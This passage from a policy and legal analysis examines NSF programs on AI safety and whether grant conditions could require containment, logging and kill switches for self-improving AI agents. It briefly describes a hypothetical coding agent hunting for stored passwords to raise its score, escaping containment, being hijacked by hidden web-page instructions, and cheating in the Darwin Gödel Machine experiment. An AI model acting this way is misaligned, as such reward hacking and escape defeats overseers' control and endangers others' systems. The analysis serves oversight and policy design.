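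| Safety Plan | The conditions under which the system is safe, and a technique for establishing how safe it is | The rule holds on an isolated machine, and a checking program inspects each new version before it runs |
| Validation | Rigorous tests of that technique | The lab runs hundreds of rounds in which the agent could raise its score by breaking the rule |

NSF's policy was to return a proposal without review if it lacked any of these sections, or if it was a Synergy proposal that did not plan experiments on an actual learning-enabled system. NSF staff could check quickly that a proposal included a safety plan. Reviewers then judged the content of the four sections, as well as intellectual merit and broader impacts.

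### What was out of scope

NSF excluded four kinds of project:

- those that applied existing machine learning methods without considering safety characteristics such as robustness or rare, extreme events
- those that studied learning-enabled systems without also focusing on their safety
- those that would improve safety mainly as a side effect of better performance on ordinary measures, such as accuracy
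- those that aimed to secure systems against adversaries

The side-effect rule is the most important of these for AI agents. A car that recognizes pedestrians more accurately will probably hit fewer of them, but manufacturers already have a reason to pay for that improvement. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) came from a meeting that Rajeev Alur of the University of Pennsylvania organized for SLES investigators and others. It makes a related argument for public funding, which is that the AI industry gives safety less priority because it is hard to make money from.

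The hypothetical lab's original proposal would have failed this test because it was for an agent that repairs software better, and any gain in public safety would have followed from that improvement. But the rule is hard to apply in borderline cases. A method for detecting unfamiliar data can make a system both safer and more accurate, so a skilled applicant could present the same work as research on safety or on performance.

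The rule on adversaries fits AI agents poorly. If hidden instructions on a web page tricked the coding agent into sending out stored passwords, that would be an attack by an outsider, so research on preventing it was out of scope. Research on preventing the agent from finding the passwords by itself, while looking for a way to raise its score, could have qualified because there would be no attacker. Yet the same barrier might stop both. At the 2025 workshop, one of the four working groups discussed attacks and defenses, and the report lists the defenses that AI agents need among its open questions.

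### Choosing projects is different from constraining them

The safety plan covered the system under study, not the way the researchers ran their experiments. A team working on self-driving cars had to explain how it would establish that its software avoided collisions. In its instructions for the plan, NSF did not ask how the team would protect bystanders while the software was still unproven. Similarly, the hypothetical lab could have written an excellent plan for its checking program and then run the agent on the shared cluster for months before the program worked, which would probably be the riskiest part of the project.

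NSF listed one special award condition for the program, an annual meeting where investigators would discuss scientific and policy issues. Grant recipients also had to acknowledge the private partners in their publications and file the usual reports. The solicitation did not require them to isolate their systems, keep logs, report accidents or stop an experiment that went wrong.

The safety plan still had some legal effect because it was part of the award. Safety was the objective of an SLES grant, so a lab that dropped it to pursue higher scores would have needed NSF's approval, rather than just reporting a change of method. This protected safety more strongly than a line about containment would in a proposal on another subject.

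The protection covers the research goal, though, and does not guarantee a safe result. A team that built its checking program, tested it honestly and found that it missed a third of the violations would have done what NSF paid for. NSF also asked for the "environmental assumptions" under which a system would be safe, and a lab's plan could list an isolated machine as an assumption without promising to use one. If the lab then ran the agent on a machine that was not isolated, its safety claim would no longer apply, but the lab might not have broken the terms of the award.

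A program like this also affects only the researchers who apply to it. A professor with no interest in safety could apply to another NSF program without writing a safety plan. The $10 million a year that NSF planned for SLES was less than 2 percent of the $636 million it spent on AI in fiscal 2024.

### What the private funders could see and decide

NSF ran the program with Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, and Good Ventures, a foundation. As part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI, Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF, a quarter of the program's planned budget. NSF would pass the money on to research projects.

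The partners could observe the review process and read the proposals, the reviews without the reviewers' names, and the summaries of panel discussions. NSF would also give them information from the projects' annual and final reports. But NSF managed the review and made the award decisions. The partners' employees could not take part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators.

This arrangement kept donors out of individual decisions, so any influence they had came mainly through the program's design. NSF described SLES as building on "joint goals" with its partners. Donor money could help NSF run another safety program while its own budget is under threat, but researchers could reasonably ask who chose the subject. NSF would have to answer by publishing the scope and criteria in advance, as it did for SLES.

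### What the program paid for

In the first round, NSF announced 11 awards worth a total of $10.9 million. They fall roughly into four groups.

| Subject | Projects and lead universities |
|---|---|
| Vehicles, robots and power grids | A monitor that can intervene when a robot or self-driving car acts unsafely (Princeton); stress tests for self-driving software (Virginia); power systems under rare conditions (Virginia Tech and Berkeley); safety assessment of autonomous systems (Nebraska-Lincoln and Augusta) |
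| Systems that learn or adapt within safety limits | Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward (Michigan, Arizona State and Ohio State; a separate project at Pennsylvania); adapting to unknown surroundings (Pennsylvania and Berkeley); adapting to unexpected changes and obstacles (Illinois and South Carolina) |
| Unfamiliar data | Detecting data unlike what a system normally meets (Wisconsin-Madison) |
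| Generative AI | Mathematical assurances that systems like ChatGPT will not stray from their intended behavior (Harvard); checking and enforcing safety limits on AI that generates sequences, such as text (UCLA and Illinois) |

Two of the 11 projects concerned generative AI. None of NSF's summaries mentions agents built on language models or systems that rewrite their own code. The proposals were due in May 2023, when few academics worked on either. According to the workshop report, the people NSF funded also came mainly from other fields: control theory, computer systems that operate physical machines, and formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a system meets a specification.

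In these fields, safety often means keeping a machine out of a known set of dangerous states. *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*, Augusta University's description of one of the first awards, gives collisions with vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians as examples of hazards to avoid.

The Illinois and South Carolina project may offer the most useful idea for self-improving agents. It builds on "Simplex", an established control engineering design in which a simple, trusted controller takes over when a more capable but unproven one approaches a dangerous state. A lab could try something similar with a coding agent, using a small program that halts the run and restores the last checked version if the agent tries to access something it should not.

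The difficulty is deciding when to step in. An engineer can specify that a drone must not hit the ceiling, but listing every harmful thing a program can do with internet access is much harder. The workshop participants saw this problem in AI more widely. They noted that formal proofs scale badly and often can't deal with properties that depend on meaning, and that programs that monitor a running system may have no reliable way to check whether its behavior is correct.

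The second round brought NSF somewhat closer to current AI. Adams (2024), in *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models*, reported an $800,000 award to Han Zhao and Tong Zhang at the University of Illinois to monitor, improve and certify foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and agents. CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches* describes another SLES project outside the first 11, which combines systems that learn a model of their surroundings with systems that learn without one. Adding these two brings the total to 13 projects, of which three concern generative or foundation models and none is described as a study of self-modification. The sample is incomplete, because NSF had planned about nine awards for the second round.

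NSF said it would count the program a success if developers could explain in ordinary words why their systems were safe to deploy and support this with rigorous evidence. The researchers were still far from that in February 2025. They agreed that safety depends on context but had no single definition of it, and the main design questions were unsolved, according to the report. Many of the projects had been running for little more than a year, so this is weak evidence against the program.

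### What followed the program

NSF has archived SLES but still funds related work in other ways. *$515K in Seed Grants Awarded by UMD-led Coalition* (Ventsias, 2026) describes an institute on trustworthy AI, led by the University of Maryland, that received $20 million from NSF and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, as much as the whole SLES budget. In August 2026 the institute gave five new projects between $40,000 and $160,000 each, on subjects that included safer drones and how people regain trust after an AI failure. NSF also made a much smaller grant in 2025, *OpenTrustLLM*, to Lehigh University for open-source work on the trustworthiness of language models.

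The Trump administration put safety research back on NSF's agenda in July 2025 with *America's AI Action Plan*. One heading calls for "AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs". Interpretability means understanding how a model reaches its output, control means keeping its behavior within limits, and robustness means working reliably under attack or in unusual conditions. According to *AI Action Plan*, an encyclopedia article, the plan directed the defense research agency DARPA to start a program on all three with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. The American Institute of Physics reported that the plan also called for the next national AI research strategy to prioritize these subjects.

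The plan also gave NSF much other work. COSSA's *Trump Administration Unveils AI Action Plan* noted that NSF and other agencies were to invest in "automated, cloud-enabled labs". Raj Korpan, a contributor to Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan*, also listed new AI research labs, places to test AI in real conditions, and a larger National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing power and data. He argued that the administration was "gutting" the agency it relied on for this work. Budget requests since then support his argument as far as funding goes, although they would cut NSF's AI programs less than the agency as a whole.

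NSF moved faster on applying AI than on AI safety. In July 2025, NSF and two companies announced $100 million for five AI research institutes and a community hub, for work on subjects such as mental health, new materials and drug development. The joint safety program, AI Forge, did not appear until June 2026.

Unlike SLES, AI Forge covers defense against adversaries. After consulting AI companies and more than 15 military and intelligence agencies, its organizers published 15 research challenges, which they plan to revise every six months. Under the heading of AI control, NSF wants tools to show that a model's behavior is "bounded, auditable and reliable", as well as groundwork for keeping more capable systems under human control. A method for confining self-improving agents would fit that description well.

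In October 2026, the Department of War (the Defense Department's current name for itself) put AI Forge's budget at $40 million, twice that of SLES. *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Initiative* (2026), a summary by the consultancy EverGlade, gives a range of about $750,000 to $3 million or more per project. Projects would last up to a year, much less than SLES allowed for difficult theoretical work.

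It is unclear how many of NSF's usual rules would apply to AI Forge projects. A nonprofit will administer the forum of universities, companies and agencies that funds and guides the projects. If the universities sign agreements with that nonprofit, they would have to follow NSF's rules only where the agreements include them. Safety is the subject of the research in NSF's announcement, as it was in SLES. The announcement does not mention precautions for the teams' own experiments.

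### Calls for AI that does research

NSF is spending larger sums on AI that carries out science. In August 2025 it offered up to $100 million for a network of "programmable cloud laboratories", which researchers can operate remotely. It planned to make up to six awards of up to $5 million a year for four years, and companies could compete alongside universities and nonprofits. The solicitation, *Test Bed*, describes "self-driving lab workflows", and NSF expects AI to help design experiments, adjust conditions while they run and plan the next steps, starting with biotechnology and materials science.

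The network is likely to grow. The Department of War has promised $200 million for such laboratories in its budget plans from fiscal 2028. Black Engineer reported in October 2026 that NSF expects to invest up to $75 million over five years in "Super Intelligence-Native Instruments" for the network. MeriTalk's *NSF Offers Up to $100K in Funding for Presidential AI Challenge* (2026) explains that the administration now uses "super intelligence" as its name for AI.

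| Program | Announced budget | Safety in the published description |
|---|---|---|
| SLES, 2023–24 | $20 million | The subject of the research, with a required safety plan for the system studied |
| AI Forge, from 2026 | $40 million | The subject of the research, through interpretability, control and robustness |
| Programmable cloud laboratories, from 2025 | Up to $100 million | A general aim of refining technologies "safely and securely" |
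| Super Intelligence-Native Instruments, planned | Up to $75 million | None reported |

Together the two automation programs could receive $175 million from NSF, more than four times the figure for AI Forge. The funding gap exaggerates the difference in priority, because laboratory equipment costs far more than theory. A full solicitation can contain requirements that are not in the announcement, and existing rules on hazardous biology would apply to some of the experiments.

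An automated laboratory is a good candidate for the kind of plan SLES required because it combines AI that acts without step-by-step approval with equipment that can cause physical damage. This applies even if the laboratory is not a self-improving agent and chooses experiments without changing its own code or training. NSF could ask applicants to state what the system must never do, the conditions under which that holds and how they will test it. NSF has already used those headings to decide which proposals to review. The plan for a working laboratory would also need to cover day-to-day operation, unlike a plan for a system that exists mainly as a research subject.

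### Paying for a check on other people's experiments

A small NSF grant from 2026 comes closer to constraining risky research than SLES or AI Forge. Help Net Security's *VERITAS project could change the way scientists secure AI* (2026) described a three-year, $896,000 award to a team led by Anita Nikolich at the University of Illinois. The award comes from an NSF cybersecurity program for research computing. VERITAS will pilot a new job, the AI Assurance Engineer, at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, which runs powerful computers for scientists.

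The engineer will review technically novel AI projects before they go live, scan model files for malicious behavior, check software for weaknesses and assess how much autonomy agents have. The project will also pilot standard records for large computing allocations that show where a model or dataset came from, how people altered it and its limits. Students will practice evaluating agents' permissions, which is close to what people running self-improving agents would need to learn first.

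If the hypothetical lab ran its agent at such a center, someone other than the professor would review the agent's access before the first overnight run. Because the center owns the computers, the review could also cover projects that NSF does not fund. But VERITAS mainly addresses poisoned data and compromised models that spoil scientific results without anyone noticing, and Help Net Security does not report whether the engineer can refuse a project. Only one center is piloting the role, and the lab's own campus cluster may have nobody in it.

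## Conditions NSF has already attached to risky or sensitive research

SLES affected only the researchers who chose to apply for it. NSF can also put a condition on every project in a field, or on every university it funds, and it has done so to address risky pathogen research, foreign influence over research, and harassment by project leaders. None of these conditions concerns AI agents, but for each one officials had to decide what it covered, who would check compliance, and what would happen to a university that broke it. Anyone drafting a condition for self-improving agents would have to decide the same things.

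### Dangerous gain-of-function biology

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Much of it is harmless, but some experiments could help a virus spread more easily or resist treatment. NSF has long refused to fund some of this work. In an older version of its rules, reproduced in the Center for Cellular Construction's *Dual Use Research of Concern*, NSF acknowledged that the White House had lifted a pause on such funding in January 2017. NSF still would not consider funding the research for "agents of concern", meaning certain high-consequence pathogens and toxins.

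The government-wide ban began with Executive Order 14292, which President Trump signed on 5 May 2025. The order suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous work until a new policy was in place. A 2024 policy on risky biology had been due to take effect on 6 May, and universities had already drawn up plans to comply with it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. NIH began carrying out the order on 7 May, and on 18 June it published a notice on terminating or suspending projects, according to its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

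Defining the banned work took much longer. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July 2026, more than 14 months after the order. It covers work with a biological agent that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes:

1. making the agent more harmful
2. weakening immunity to it or the effect of a vaccine
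3. making it resist treatment or evade detection
4. making it more stable or easier to spread
5. changing which species or tissues it infects
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

The work must also be capable of causing serious harm to society, such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals. Cobb (2026) explained in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier rules relied on a limited list of regulated pathogens. A list is easy to check but misses organisms that nobody has thought to add. A test based on outcomes covers those organisms but requires scientists to predict what an experiment will do.

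To limit guesswork, the government treats research as having the potential for an outcome if scientists with relevant expertise would expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". An outcome that is technically possible but highly unlikely does not count. Federal agencies may not fund dangerous gain-of-function research. They may fund "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research only after an independent review body has recommended treating the project as outside the banned category.

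The professor must first state in writing whether a proposed project meets either definition. If it might, a university committee of at least five people with relevant expertise analyzes the risks and helps write a mitigation plan. A designated university official certifies that the application is truthful, and the funding agency looks for cases the university missed. The national review body then has 90 days, where practicable, to make its recommendation. It may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which professors reported nothing of concern. NSF has no comparable routine audit of its research-conduct training certifications, some of which the Inspector General found to be empty.

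After an award, the university committee must check at least once a year that the professor is following the mitigation plan. If the work at any point may meet the definition of dangerous research, the professor must stop immediately and notify the university and the agency within 24 hours. These duties are much stricter than NSF's request to hear about "events of unusual interest", which is the closest duty the hypothetical lab would have if its coding agent escaped.

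A university or professor who breaks the rules can lose current funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. The government may treat one researcher's violation as the university's own. Universities must also agree that their compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them. That term comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue recipients who obtain money by false statements. Agencies must put these terms in every life sciences award, including "other transactions," which the PAPPG does not cover.

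Agencies were supposed to set up the review body by 18 October 2026 and issue guidance to universities by 17 November. The award terms and the university committees are due by 16 January 2027. The suspension from May 2025 continues until an agency has issued its guidance and the review system exists. NSF planned to write the ban into the GFA, which is still a draft. Rock-Torcivia reported that in the June version, NSF said it "will not fund" research that would lead to dangerous gain of function.

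### Why work on computers is exempt

Both the government-wide policy and NSF's June draft exempt research done only on computers. Under the policy, scientists may build models and software and use them to design new biological agents, unless the project involves a foreign institution or person on the government's list of concern. The ban applies once a proposal includes plans to make or modify the designed agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) noted that the administration had chosen to monitor AI in biology instead of barring funding for it. The White House science office will convene a group of agencies to do the monitoring.

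If the hypothetical lab adapted its agent to design viral proteins, the agent could rewrite itself and produce designs every night without breaking the ban. But the rule would apply if the professor proposed to have a colleague make one of the viruses.

Exempting computer work is reasonable in biology because a design on a screen cannot infect anyone. The exemption is less reassuring than it used to be, since a published design could help someone else do the dangerous part. But a self-improving agent that acts on computer networks has no later laboratory step at which a rule could apply. If the agent breaks into another department's files, the harm happens while the program is running. A condition copied from biology with this exemption would therefore not cover any of the experiment.

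### Objections to the biology ban

Infectious disease and biosafety experts argued in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) that limiting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Scientists sometimes alter a pathogen to learn which changes to watch for in nature, and a ban may prevent this.

The U.S. government had anticipated this objection. The policy does not prohibit the development of essential medical products, and officials weigh the possible benefit of a countermeasure against the potential harm to society. Reviewers can also decide a case within 30 days if the work responds to a declared emergency or is critical to national security. These provisions help scientists who already know they are working on a vaccine more than those doing basic research whose medical use becomes clear only later.

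In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director presented the policy as the first explicit prohibition on such research. That is true of the government as a whole, although NSF had already refused to fund some of this research. The policy is at least the fifth federal document on the subject since 2012, so universities have had to change their procedures repeatedly. A definition of risky AI research would probably need revising at least as often.

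The government concedes that it would need new legislation to stop everyone in the United States from doing dangerous research. But universities that take federal life sciences money must report such research to their main federal funder each year, even when someone else pays for it.

### Research security and the TRUST pilot

To guard against interference by foreign governments, NSF makes senior researchers disclose their outside positions and funding, bars those in certain foreign talent programs, and requires training. For a few projects, it also assesses whether the research itself raises a security concern.

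Congress ordered this assessment in the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 and in the fiscal 2023 appropriations act. NSF first commissioned advice from JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the government. In a 2019 report, JASON had warned NSF against closing itself off from foreign researchers, whom it found essential to American science. NSF announced its process in June 2024 in *Trusted Research Using Safeguards and Transparency (TRUST)* (2024).

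TRUST has three branches. In two of them, NSF's research security staff look for worrying appointments or sources of money, and for anything the researchers failed to disclose. They then decide whether to ask the university for more information. In the third, a team of five or six considers whether the project poses foreseeable national security risks. The team includes NSF program staff, NSF security staff and subject experts, and officials from other agencies observe when needed. If the team finds a sufficient risk, NSF and the university discuss how to reduce it.

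NSF wanted "minimally disruptive" measures that would let the research go ahead. NSF's research security chief, Rebecca Keiser, told AIP that even a serious concern would not necessarily end a project. NSF might ask defense officials whether the work belonged in their area instead. She also acknowledged "real concern" about bringing outsiders into NSF's review of proposals.

According to Cobb, the June 2026 draft of the GFA would pilot TRUST in place of NSF's power to return a proposal unread over security concerns. Applicants would have a chance to fix the problem, and NSF would learn more about projects that applicants, if rejected, might carry out with other money.

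### Whether TRUST covers AI

NSF started with quantum research, applying TRUST from fiscal 2025 to proposals that had passed merit review. It planned to eventually extend the process to all the key technology areas in the CHIPS Act, including AI, so a proposal for a self-improving agent would fall within the plan.

It is unclear how far NSF has expanded TRUST. Stony Brook University's *National Science Foundation (NSF) Research Security Guidance* describes it as the framework for NSF's whole research security program, which suggests that the agency now uses it well beyond quantum projects. But the June 2026 draft still called it a pilot. NSF does not appear to have published how many proposals it has reviewed under TRUST, in AI or any other field, or what measures it has asked universities to take.

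Even if TRUST does reach the hypothetical lab, the review might not cover containment, meaning the risk that the agent would damage the campus cluster by itself. The staff would ask whether the professor had undisclosed foreign funding, and the team might ask whether a hostile government could use the agent to attack software. If NSF wanted someone to check containment before an award, it could add a computer security specialist to an existing process.

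### From case-by-case review to a ban

On 8 July 2026, NSF announced that it would ban the use of its money for research in collaboration with organizations on federal restricted lists, or with their employees. According to WashU's *Federal Agency Updates Digest* (2026), the ban replaces case reviews. Senior researchers would also have to give up positions at these organizations and any research money from them. The ban is due to take effect with the GFA.

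The UC Office of the President supported targeted security measures but objected to how NSF had written them. The lists generally name organizations, not their employees, and can change during an award, so a university might break the rule without knowing. NSF had also left the criteria and procedures for TRUST out of the draft. The university system asked NSF to publish them, have a person review any computer-generated warning, and let researchers correct mistakes.

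The same draft would have required universities to report "other research security violations" within 30 days, without defining them. The UC office wanted a list of reportable events and time to establish the facts. A rule requiring labs to report any "AI safety incident" would invite the same complaint.

NSF accepted some of this in its October draft, which adopted definitions from statutes, protected open scientific exchange and tied the ban to named government lists, as FASEB's *Comments of the Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology* (2026) acknowledged. The lists make the ban easier to follow because a research office can check whether a collaborator is on them. They do not settle how NSF would judge the national security risk of a project with no listed collaborators.

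A concern raised under TRUST is likely to lead to a delay or an agreed change to the project. False or missing disclosures are more serious, and the June draft warned of criminal, civil or administrative penalties for them.

### The 2018 harassment term

The harassment term concerns personal conduct, but it is the clearest example of NSF writing a new duty and applying it to every recipient. NSF announced in *Important Notice No. 144*, issued on 8 February 2018, that universities would have to report findings of harassment by the people leading its projects. Offord reported in *NSF Unveils New Sexual Harassment Policy* that Jane Willenbring, an NSF-funded researcher who had worked in Antarctica, considered isolated field sites especially prone to harassment.

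NSF published the proposed term for comment on 5 March. According to AERA's *NSF to Require Awardee Institutions to Report Sexual Harassment Findings*, NSF received nearly 200 comments in 60 days and met with professional societies in July. It published the final text, *Notification Requirements Regarding Findings of Sexual Harassment* (2018), on 21 September. From 22 October, the term applied to new awards and to existing ones that received more money. The process took eight and a half months, and the final notice does not cite a law ordering NSF to act.

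The university must tell NSF within ten business days if it finds that a PI or co-PI violated its rules or the law on harassment or sexual assault. It must also report if it places the person on leave or restricts their duties because of such a finding or an investigation. These requirements apply even if the conduct was unrelated to the NSF project, but they do not cover students or other staff on the award.

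NSF relies on universities' own findings of sexual harassment, so it doesn't have to investigate what happened. The universities' policies and the law define the term, and a finding counts only once the person has exhausted any appeals. NSF then consults the university and considers the safety of the people on the project, the effect on the research and what the university has done to keep the work going. It can have the project leader replaced or reduce the award. If neither is available or adequate, it can suspend or terminate the award.

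Universities' main objection was to reporting people before an investigation was complete. They often use temporary leave to protect everyone involved, and they feared that having to report it would make them reluctant to do so. They also worried that students might stay silent if a complaint could cost them their funding. In its published replies, NSF said it was confident that universities would still use leave where safety required it. It considered its existing approval rules for absent leaders insufficient and thought it unwise to wait three months for a university's request. NSF also promised to discuss alternatives before ending an award.

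In response, NSF extended the deadline from seven business days to ten, dropped a requirement to submit a plan for continuing the project, and added definitions. It also let partner organizations report directly, so that the lead university would not have to handle their confidential files. NSF declined a request from universities for an appeals process within the agency because the universities had their own.

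NSF's reply about leave was a prediction. The agency later planned surveys and interviews to decide whether the term needed changes, according to ClassWeekly, which copies federal paperwork filings. Other agencies had already followed NSF's example. NASA adopted a similar term in its *Reporting Requirements Regarding Findings of Harassment, Sexual Harassment* (2020), and NIH requires universities to report within 30 days if they remove or discipline a project leader over harassment, bullying or retaliation.

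NSF also has to keep renewing OMB's approval of the form it uses to track harassment reports. PolicyRisk's *NSF Graduate Panel Extended Two More Years*, a digest of federal notices, describes a request to reinstate the form, with comments due on 1 December 2026. If the approval has lapsed, NSF could have trouble penalizing a university for not filling in the form, because the Paperwork Reduction Act generally protects people who ignore an unapproved request for information. An incident form for AI agents would need the same renewals.

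### What a condition on self-improving agents could borrow

| | Gain-of-function biology | Research security (TRUST) | Harassment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Executive order, May 2025 | CHIPS and Science Act, August 2022, and a later appropriations act | NSF notice, February 2018 |
| Legal instrument | Government-wide policy that agencies write into award terms | NSF memorandum for the pilot, alongside disclosure and training rules in the PAPPG | Award term, after public comment |
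| What it covers | Work with a risk of seven outcomes and serious harm to society, except work done only on computers | Proposals in key technology areas, beginning with quantum | Findings and interim measures against leaders of any NSF project |
| Who checks | Professor, university committee, funding agency and national review body | NSF security staff and a team of five or six | University investigates, and NSF decides what happens to the award |
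| Sanction | Loss of funding and up to five years' ineligibility | Changes to the project, with separate penalties for false disclosure | Replacement of the leader, less money, suspension or termination |
| Time from demand to force | Two days for NIH's first notice, over 14 months for the definition, and up to six more for award terms | About 26 months to the start of the pilot | Eight and a half months |

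NSF put the harassment term in place quickly, partly because it could rely on definitions and investigators that universities already had. The biology policy required new committees, but many universities already had biosafety staff who could serve on them. TRUST took the longest to start, and its national security test is still the hardest for an outsider to apply.

No comparable federal definition exists for self-improving agents. Checking whether an agent changes its own code or weights and keeps the result would be easy, but a rule based on that alone would cover a program that edits its own written playbook as well as one that rewrites itself with open internet access. The biology policy avoids a similar problem by defining the research it covers by both the type of change and the harm it could cause. Experts may find it harder to agree on the harm from an AI agent, since some regard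 the research as ordinary computer science, while few would dispute that a more transmissible virus is dangerous.

Universities have staff who could enforce a rule. A campus security office can find out whether an agent entered another department's files, and the cluster's managers can stop the agent. But they do not normally review experiments in advance, and the VERITAS engineer who would do so is a pilot position at one center. No NSF office is responsible for overseeing risky AI experiments. The White House science office's AI group will look only at the use of AI in biology.

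There is also less outside demand for NSF to attach conditions to AI research. Congress told NSF to have applicants consider societal risk, but it did not single out autonomous agents, and NSF has not carried out the instruction. The AI Action Plan calls for research on controlling AI but does not require precautions in the labs that do it. The harassment term suggests that NSF could act without a specific order. But civil rights law already made universities responsible for investigating complaints, so NSF was asking them to report decisions they had to make anyway.

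NSF could come closest to that arrangement by asking universities to report breaches that their security offices have confirmed. The hypothetical lab would then have no say in whether its agent's escape was serious enough to report. But an escape that the security office never heard about would go unreported, so the lab would also need a duty to tell that office.

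## Whether NSF could lawfully require safety measures for self-improving agents

Whether a grant condition is lawful depends heavily on its wording, so a specific text is easier to judge than the general idea. The condition below is the author's illustration for the hypothetical lab's $600,000 grant. NSF has not proposed it.

> This condition applies when award funds support running an AI system that acts over many steps without a person approving each one, changes its own code, tools, training data or weights, and keeps the change. Before the first run, the recipient must send NSF a plan naming every file, computer and network address the system may reach, and must block access to all others. The recipient must record the system's actions and changes where the system cannot alter the record, and keep that record for three years. The recipient must notify NSF within five business days of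 learning that the system went beyond the plan. The recipient must also name a person, other than the principal investigator, who can stop the system at any time, and must get NSF's written approval before the system may change its own training data or weights.

The lab's agent already meets this definition, so the first five clauses would apply from the start. The lab's containment plan would list the agent's folder on the campus cluster, the commercial language model and a site for software packages. If the student later gave the agent an open internet connection, the lab would immediately break the condition, whereas under the present rules it might only owe NSF a notice that its methods had changed. The sixth clause would apply only if the lab later let the agent retrain a model.

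Parts of the specimen have precedents in the National Academies committee's recommendations on reporting risks and in Stanford's ethics review. The nearest federal example is President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. It told agencies that fund life sciences research to make recipients buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow a federal screening framework, because AI might help someone design a pathogen. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. These measures dealt with what researchers write, discuss or buy, while the specimen would also control how they run an experiment.

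### What Congress has authorized

NSF cannot rely on inherent power to set such terms. *OMB Proposes Significant Revisions to the Uniform Guidance for Grants and Agreements*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains that an agency can sign purchase contracts without specific permission from Congress but needs a statute to give grants.

NSF's governing statute is the National Science Foundation Act of 1950. Congress created the agency to promote science and "to advance the national health, prosperity, and welfare". The act lets NSF "do all things necessary" to carry out its provisions, and make whatever "contracts or other arrangements" it deems necessary for scientific work. The act doesn't mention the safety of experiments, but it also doesn't limit NSF to financial conditions.

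A university could argue that these words let NSF choose which research to fund, but not how researchers do it. Courts would decide that question themselves, because the Supreme Court told them in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. But the Court also accepted that Congress can give an agency discretion, and "deems necessary" is the kind of phrase that does so. NSF has also set terms on the conduct of research for decades, so the university would probably lose.

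Section 10343, the 2022 provision on societal risk, gives NSF limited support for requiring safety measures, because it requires applicants to address societal risks but lets them choose whether to offer precautions. An opponent could argue that Congress deliberately made precautions voluntary. NSF could answer that the provision governs the content of proposals and does not change its older power over award terms. NSF would be safer citing the 1950 act as its authority, and Section 10343 only as evidence that Congress wants it to take these risks seriously.

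The specimen would still rank low among the sources of grant law. The Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026) puts a program's statute first, then federal regulations, then agency guidance and award terms. Any regulation that conflicted with the specimen would override it.

NSF would also have to give reasons, because a court can set aside an agency's decision as arbitrary if the agency ignored relevant evidence or did not explain itself. The cheating in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment would be useful evidence for the duty to keep logs where the agent cannot alter them. It is weaker evidence for the containment clause, because the agent cheated inside the experiment and did not break out of it, so NSF would need other examples to support that clause.

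### Clear notice, and why the definition is the weakest clause

In *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981), the Supreme Court considered a law that gave states money for services to people with developmental disabilities and declared that these people had a right to appropriate treatment in the least restrictive setting. The Court held that this declaration did not bind Pennsylvania, because Congress must state a funding condition clearly enough for the recipient to decide knowingly whether to accept the money. The Court has since applied similar reasoning to private recipients. In *Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller* (2022), it asked what damages a physical therapy business could have expected to owe when it took federal money.

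Most of the specimen does well on this test. A research office would know what it means to keep a log for three years, report within five business days or name a person. The containment clause has a smaller problem, because software sites often deliver files from changing network addresses and a lab could not list them all. The clause would be clearer and easier to comply with if it named the approved services and required labs to send all traffic through a proxy.

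The definition of covered work is much weaker. It looks precise, but several ordinary projects fall on its edge.

| Project | Covered by clause 1? | Would a careful official want it covered? |
|---|---|---|
| The hypothetical lab's coding agent on the shared cluster | Yes | Yes |
| An agent that edits a written playbook on a machine with no internet connection | Unclear, because the playbook may or may not be a "tool" | Probably not |
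| A commercial assistant that saves notes about how a lab likes its code | Unclear, for the same reason | No |
| An agent that writes a separate, better agent and leaves itself unchanged | Arguably not | Yes |
| The lab's agent, if the student installs each new version with one keystroke | Arguably not, because a person keeps the change | Yes |

The last two rows matter most, since a lab could avoid the condition by redesigning its experiment to fit one of them without making it any safer. The second and third rows would trouble universities more, because a research office that could not tell whether the condition covered note-taking software might report everything or nothing.

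A second test would exclude most of the harmless cases by applying the condition only if the system might reach a computer, account or network that the research team does not control. Like the biology policy, this test would consider possible harm as well as the type of change. It would also encourage labs to isolate their agents, because an agent run on a disconnected machine would be exempt. But nobody at NSF would then check whether the machine was really disconnected. To close the other gap, the definition would have to include systems that create or alter other agents, and count a person's approval only if that person had read the change.

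NSF could remove much of the remaining doubt by deciding before each award whether the project is covered and recording the decision in the award notice. The university would then know what it was accepting. This would not help if the project changed later. For example, a lab could start with an ordinary coding agent and add self-modification in its second year, and the university would again have to interpret the definition itself.

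Some judges also doubt that an agency can clarify a funding condition that Congress left ambiguous. In 2023 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the Treasury could not use a regulation to clarify an ambiguous condition on pandemic aid to states. NSF is in a stronger position because it chooses each project and the university accepts a written agreement containing the condition. Congress could remove the doubt with a sentence in an appropriations act.

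### Relatedness and coercion

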